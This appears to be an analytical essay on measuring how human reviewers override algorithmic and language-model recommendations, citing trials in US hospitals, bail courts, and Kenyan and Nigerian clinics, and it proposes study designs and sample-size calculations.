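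The VHA also randomised how much pressure it put on medical centres. Half of them received a notice threatening extra oversight if they completed too few reviews (*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*). The threshold was 97% (*Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*), and the consequences included compulsory action plans (the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy*).

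The threat did not have the intended effect. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, found no link between the threat and adverse events or deaths. Patients at the threatened centres were less likely to get a review. The threat was aimed at the centres, so it may not have had consequences for the clinicians who had to find time for the reviews, though that wouldn't explain why they did fewer.

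### Alerts that interrupt

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller obstacle, the effort of dismissing a pop-up. As patients checked in at neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, software estimated their risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the clinician randomly got either a pop-up or just a notice in a side panel. Hovering over the notice brought up the same message.

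The trial covered 596 visits between August 2022 and February 2023. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. Both groups had the same prediction available, so the interruption must account for the difference.

Clinicians recorded an assessment in the patient's notes in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. About half of the assessments they said they would do after a pop-up therefore do not appear in the notes, and may not have been done.

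The figure for the side-panel notice may be too low. All 11 recorded assessments in that group came from the 12 visits where the clinician responded to the notice. Yet a year earlier, with no alert, clinicians in the same clinics recorded an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. They probably still recorded some assessments without responding to the notice, and the trial may have missed these.

The trial provides no evidence that the extra assessments prevented suicide attempts. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients in the month after a visit. Walsh and colleagues found no attempts and no recorded suicidal thoughts in either group. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the hospital's records were incomplete. If the model overestimated the risk, many of the clinicians who dismissed the pop-up may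 have been right to do so.

### A hard stop in Philadelphia

A trial that began in August 2006 tested an alert that was much harder to override than usual. The alert applied a fixed rule about drugs, not a risk score. The trial included 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. When clinicians in one group ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect, the alert almost completely blocked the order. The other group worked under the usual system.

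The blocking alert was very effective at changing prescriptions. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed as a result.

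The hard stop produced 194 alerts. Clinicians followed 111 of them, about 85 more than the 26 or so expected at the control group's rate. There were also 4 known delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which these figures don't show.

The trial's measure of success also did not distinguish good departures from bad ones. If a patient urgently needed both drugs and the clinician gave up on prescribing them together, that would count as a desired response.

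Hard stops are an extreme way of making departures harder. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the clinician. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. But one alert, meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses around heart surgery, was followed by more surgical wound infections. Prescribing can change as intended while patients do worse, if the advice is wrong for some of them.

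### Judges before an election

The causal evidence is better for public scrutiny than for written reasons, because election dates are fixed in advance. Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 bail hearings held between November 2016 and July 2019. They compared how decisions changed around the 2017 vote among 17 judges who faced re-election and 38 who didn't.

The judges facing re-election followed more detention recommendations just before the vote, then returned to their usual release decisions soon after. Their ability to predict misconduct is unlikely to have changed and then changed back within a few months, so the more likely reason is the political risk of releasing someone against a detention recommendation. However, the evidence comes from 17 judges in one competitive partisan election, and scrutiny may be weaker where incumbents rarely face a challenger.

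Pretrial misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. However, the extra detentions may have reduced misconduct by an amount the study couldn't detect.

The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases. Suppose the election reduced releases in those cases by 15 percentage points, so that judges jailed 30 more of every 1,000 defendants. If 29% of those 30 would have misbehaved, the same rate as among high scorers released in the mid-Atlantic study, jailing them would prevent misconduct by about 9 people and detain about 21 who would have behaved. The misconduct rate would fall by about 0.9 percentage points. But the 17 judges heard only about 865 cases a quarter, and with so few cases, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 1 point.

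## Testing human review of generative AI recommendations

A researcher can identify a bail judge's override by comparing the recommended action with the judge's decision in the court record. Advice from a language model rarely leaves two entries that can be compared this way. A nurse may receive four suggestions in one paragraph, or a benefits officer may receive a complete draft of a letter refusing a claim. The reviewer keeps some of the text, rewrites some and ignores the rest.

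Generative AI recommendations often aren't based on a score, so researchers have no cut-off around which to compare cases. A written instruction to the model can't replace a cut-off, because the model may not follow it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model at two clinics in Nigeria and told it to address high blood pressure only when a patient showed signs of a severe heart condition. Yet their published sample reply, about a woman with a leg joint problem, begins with advice to recheck her blood pressure.

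Reviewers may also choose when to ask for advice. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, first gave its clinicians a button to request feedback from a model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in about 60% of visits. If clinicians ask for help mainly with difficult cases, comparing visits with and without a request can make the tool look harmful.

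Researchers can avoid this by randomly giving some clinicians access to the tool and counting all their visits, including those where they didn't use it. They can then estimate the effect in the visits where clinicians used the tool by dividing the effect of access by the share of visits in which they used it, as in the fuzzy design described earlier.

The tool may change during a study, because suppliers replace models and agencies rewrite the instructions. A long trial may therefore estimate the average effect of several tools. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers can calculate later what a risk-score rule would have recommended, but with a language model they have to save every reply, along with the model version, the instructions and whatever the reviewer typed.

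The model's advice depends partly on what the reviewer types. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the symptom notes in the health workers' plans with a physician's notes on the same patients, then generated the advice again. Recommendations about laboratory tests that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient. Some bad advice therefore resulted from the workers' own notes, though most of the disagreement remained.

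### Counting overrides in edited text

The number of words a reviewer changes is a poor measure of whether they overrode the model. Suppose a model drafts a letter that refuses a benefit claim and demands repayment of $400. One officer rewrites every sentence in a kinder tone but keeps the refusal and the $400 demand, so the decision is unchanged. Another officer overrides the amount by deleting one zero, which reduces the repayment to $40.

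A better definition of an override starts with a list of the actions that matter, which researchers should write before the study begins. For each action *k*, let *Aₖ* = 1 if adopting the draft unchanged would lead to that action, and *Dₖ* = 1 if the action happens. The reviewer overrides the draft on action *k* when *Dₖ* differs from *Aₖ*. This includes actions the reviewer added that the draft left out.

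To apply the definition, coders list the actions in the draft and the final version without knowing which is which. Where possible, researchers should take the final action from the records of the system that carries it out, such as a pharmacy or payment system. They also need a rule for vague advice, such as whether skipping a test counts as an override when the recommendation was to "consider" it. Either answer is defensible, but the choice can change the results a lot, so it's best to make it in advance.

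Reviewers sometimes change an action without meaning to. In one Nigerian case, a health worker received advice from the model to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. A count of edits would include this change as a response to the advice, even though it was the opposite of the advice.

As with any override rate, agreement doesn't show deference, so researchers still need comparable cases without the advice.

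### Two studies at clinics in Kenya

Penda replaced its button with AI Consult, a new version of the tool that checks visits automatically. When a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to act on.

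From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in Nairobi. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have displayed. Korom and colleagues analysed about 39,600 visits to 106 clinicians. (The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.)

Penda tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning the model's last response on at least one part of the record was still red. The silent alerts provide the same rate for clinicians who saw no advice, so the difference between the groups is an effect of showing the advice. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests the pop-ups changed very little. Later it fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

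In February, Penda adjusted the model's instructions and made the software faster. From March, it also coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Korom and colleagues see the larger effects after February as evidence that the coaching worked, but the February changes could also explain them.

The left-in-red rate is also an imperfect measure of decisions, because the model's only input is the written record. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence that justifies the original treatment.

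Separately, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, the published figures imply treatment errors in about 49% of visits with AI Consult and 57% without it. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool in relative terms. But these physicians also saw only the written record, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff are co-authors.

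A later trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

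Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably reverses because the two groups came from a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group. The adjusted estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a modest benefit is possible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

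The notes improved again, with experts rating the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The trial found no clear change in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, although NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news item from a research centre that took part, treats the better notes as better decision-making. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, which suggests some change in actual treatment, but Agweyu and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

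A panel of experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% if it includes only complete rejections, and 80% if it also includes partial ones.

The panel thought that clinicians' responses were unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Counting each recommended action separately would show what they left out, but not how much of the advice they would have carried out anyway, because Penda had switched the tool off for the control group.

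### Decisions before and after advice in Nigeria

Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers in the city of Kano saw 660 patients in a study by Abaluck and colleagues. The worker wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving feedback from a language model, which the paper doesn't name. The study recorded both plans. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the treatment, so neither plan affected the patient's care.

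This design shows what the same person decides about the same patient with and without advice, which a trial that randomises access can't show. But people may improve a plan just by looking at it again. A control group that reconsidered its plans without advice would show how much of the change came from the second look. The workers had also committed to a plan before they saw the feedback, so they may have relied on the feedback less than people who start from a model's draft would.

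The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their choice of tests for 33%. To connect these changes to the advice, Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to split the feedback into separate recommendations. GPT-5 then labelled each one by whether the worker followed it and whether following it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The feedback contained nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed 34% of them. The table gives the share they followed, calculated from the published averages.

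| Subject of the recommendation | Followed when it would bring the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it would move the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care instructions | 34% | 11% |
| Patient history and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the workers did little to filter out unhelpful advice. That is true overall, but the workers were noticeably more selective about prescriptions and care instructions than about tests. Human review could therefore be useful for some parts of a model's output even if it appears to achieve almost nothing on average.

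The physician's plan is only a rough standard, since physicians make mistakes too. GPT-5's labels also need checking, because they imply that the workers' prescriptions moved closer to the physicians' on balance, while a direct comparison of the prescriptions found almost no improvement.

The benefit also depended on who judged the plans. Academic physicians read the records of 59 patients, most of whom had serious errors or large changes in their plans, and found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients found errors only 4 points less often, a difference that chance could explain. The academic physicians had more training and may have been right. But if good writing influenced them, the ratings of notes in Kenya may also overstate the benefit to patients.

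### Advice that is wrong

Routine use may produce too little bad advice to show whether reviewers would catch it. In Kenya, the panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Researchers can study wrong advice more easily with written test cases, which put nobody at risk.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions correctly 71% of the time on their own and 83% of the time with a language model. They were more likely to follow the model when its answer had a supporting citation, even if the answer was wrong. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong, physicians resisted its advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

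The citations apparently made physicians more willing to follow advice of any quality. But participants judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. An experiment that randomly added or removed the citations could distinguish between these explanations.

Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

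With test cases, researchers can also let the model decide alone, which few hospitals would allow with patients. *AI Consilium* cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. The physicians' discretion seems to have lowered performance compared with the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

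These comparisons probably favour the model. A written case contains all the relevant facts in a form the model can read, so physicians can't contribute anything that only they have noticed, as they might at the bedside.

### Choosing a design for the setting

The best design depends on what the agency can control and on which effect it wants to know.

| Situation | Design | What it can estimate |
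|---|---|---|
| The agency can run the model without displaying its advice | Withhold the advice at random | Effect of showing the advice |
| Many reviewers handle similar drafts | Send each draft to a random reviewer | Differences between reviewers |
| Somebody can stop a decision before it takes effect | Insert known errors at random | Share of those errors that reviewers catch |
| The supplier replaces the model on a known date | Compare cases whose advice changed with cases whose advice didn't | Effect of changing the advice |
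| Only drafts below a confidence score go to a reviewer | Compare drafts on either side of the cut-off | Effect of human discretion near the cut-off |

Randomly routing AI drafts to reviewers works like assigning bail cases to judges by rota. Suppose three benefits officers each receive 500 randomly chosen drafts, 30% of them refusals, and the officers' final refusal rates are 30%, 29% and 18%. The third officer clearly changes many outcomes, but the other two might agree with the drafts, approve them unread or make changes that cancel out.

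Comparing officers doesn't show what would happen without review. For low-stakes letters that are easy to correct, the agency could send a random tenth of the drafts without review. The difference between the reviewed and unreviewed letters would measure the effect of human review.

Deliberately inserting errors tests whether reviewers notice them, without having to wait for an accident like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose an insurer puts a wrong payment amount into 200 drafts and reviewers correct 120 of them, or 60%. In the same period, they correct 90 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as the inserted ones, there were about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 of them, and reviewers missed about 60.

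The insurer would have to hold every altered draft after the review and restore the correct amount before paying anyone. It should exclude urgent claims from the tests and tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which drafts are altered. It should also record how often reviewers wrongly "correct" amounts that were right. The estimate of 60 missed errors could still be far from the true number, because invented errors may be more obvious than real ones and frequent tests may make reviewers more careful than usual.

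An agency can use a model update to estimate how recommendations affect reviewers' decisions if it keeps its old inputs. Suppose a supplier replaces a model on 1 June, and the agency runs both versions on all its claims from May and June. In one group of claims, the old version recommends refusal and the new one recommends approval. In another, the two versions agree. If the approval rate rises from May to June by 12 percentage points in the first group and 2 points in the second, the estimated effect is 10 points, meaning that reviewers' decisions followed the change in advice in about 1 case in 10.

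This is a difference-in-differences estimate, and it fails if the update also changes how much reviewers trust the advice that stayed the same. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the agency should run each version several times and exclude claims on which a version gives inconsistent answers. An update that comes with a new screen layout or a training course, as at Penda, is much less useful.

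A cut-off on a confidence score can determine whether anyone reviews a case, so researchers can compare reviewed and unreviewed cases. Suppose an insurer pays claims automatically when a model's confidence is at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a reviewer. If audits find errors in 4% of payments just above the cut-off and 3% just below it, review prevents about 1 error per 100 claims near that point. Reviewers might do much better or much worse on claims with a confidence score of 0.50.

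This works only if the software records a precise number. If the model tends to give round figures such as 0.90 and 0.95, few claims will lie close to the cut-off. The colours in AI Consult would not work, because the model assigns them from written descriptions and examples.

### How many cases and how many reviewers

Suppose an agency wants to know whether reviewers change more outcomes when they see the source documents beside each draft. They currently change the final action in 5% of cases, and the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 7%. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.07, the number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is

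*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 2,200.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

This formula treats every case as independent. If the agency randomises reviewers instead of cases, one reviewer's cases all reflect the same habits, so each extra case adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between reviewers. With *m* cases per reviewer, the agency has to multiply the sample by

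1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 100 cases per reviewer and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, and each arm needs about 13,100 cases. The table shows the results for other caseloads.

| Cases per reviewer | Multiplier | Cases per arm | Reviewers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 4,300 | 215 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 13,100 | 131 |
| 500 | 25.95 | 57,300 | 115 |

Collecting more cases from the same reviewers soon stops helping. Even with unlimited cases per reviewer, each arm would need about 110 reviewers, which is more than many agencies employ.

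Randomising cases within each reviewer's workload requires far fewer reviewers. About 44 reviewers with 100 cases each would be enough for the whole trial, if the source documents affect all reviewers similarly and reviewers don't carry habits from one kind of case to the other.

The answer also depends heavily on ρ, which the agency should estimate from its own records. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a multiplier of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of only 0.006. With that value, the agency would need about 3,400 cases per arm instead of 13,100. But they studied patients' recovery, which depends on much besides the clinician. How often a reviewer edits a draft is largely a personal habit, so the agency's ρ is likely to be higher.

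Detecting differences in serious harms requires much larger samples. The Kenyan trial recorded only 33 hospital admissions and deaths. Simulations reported by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.
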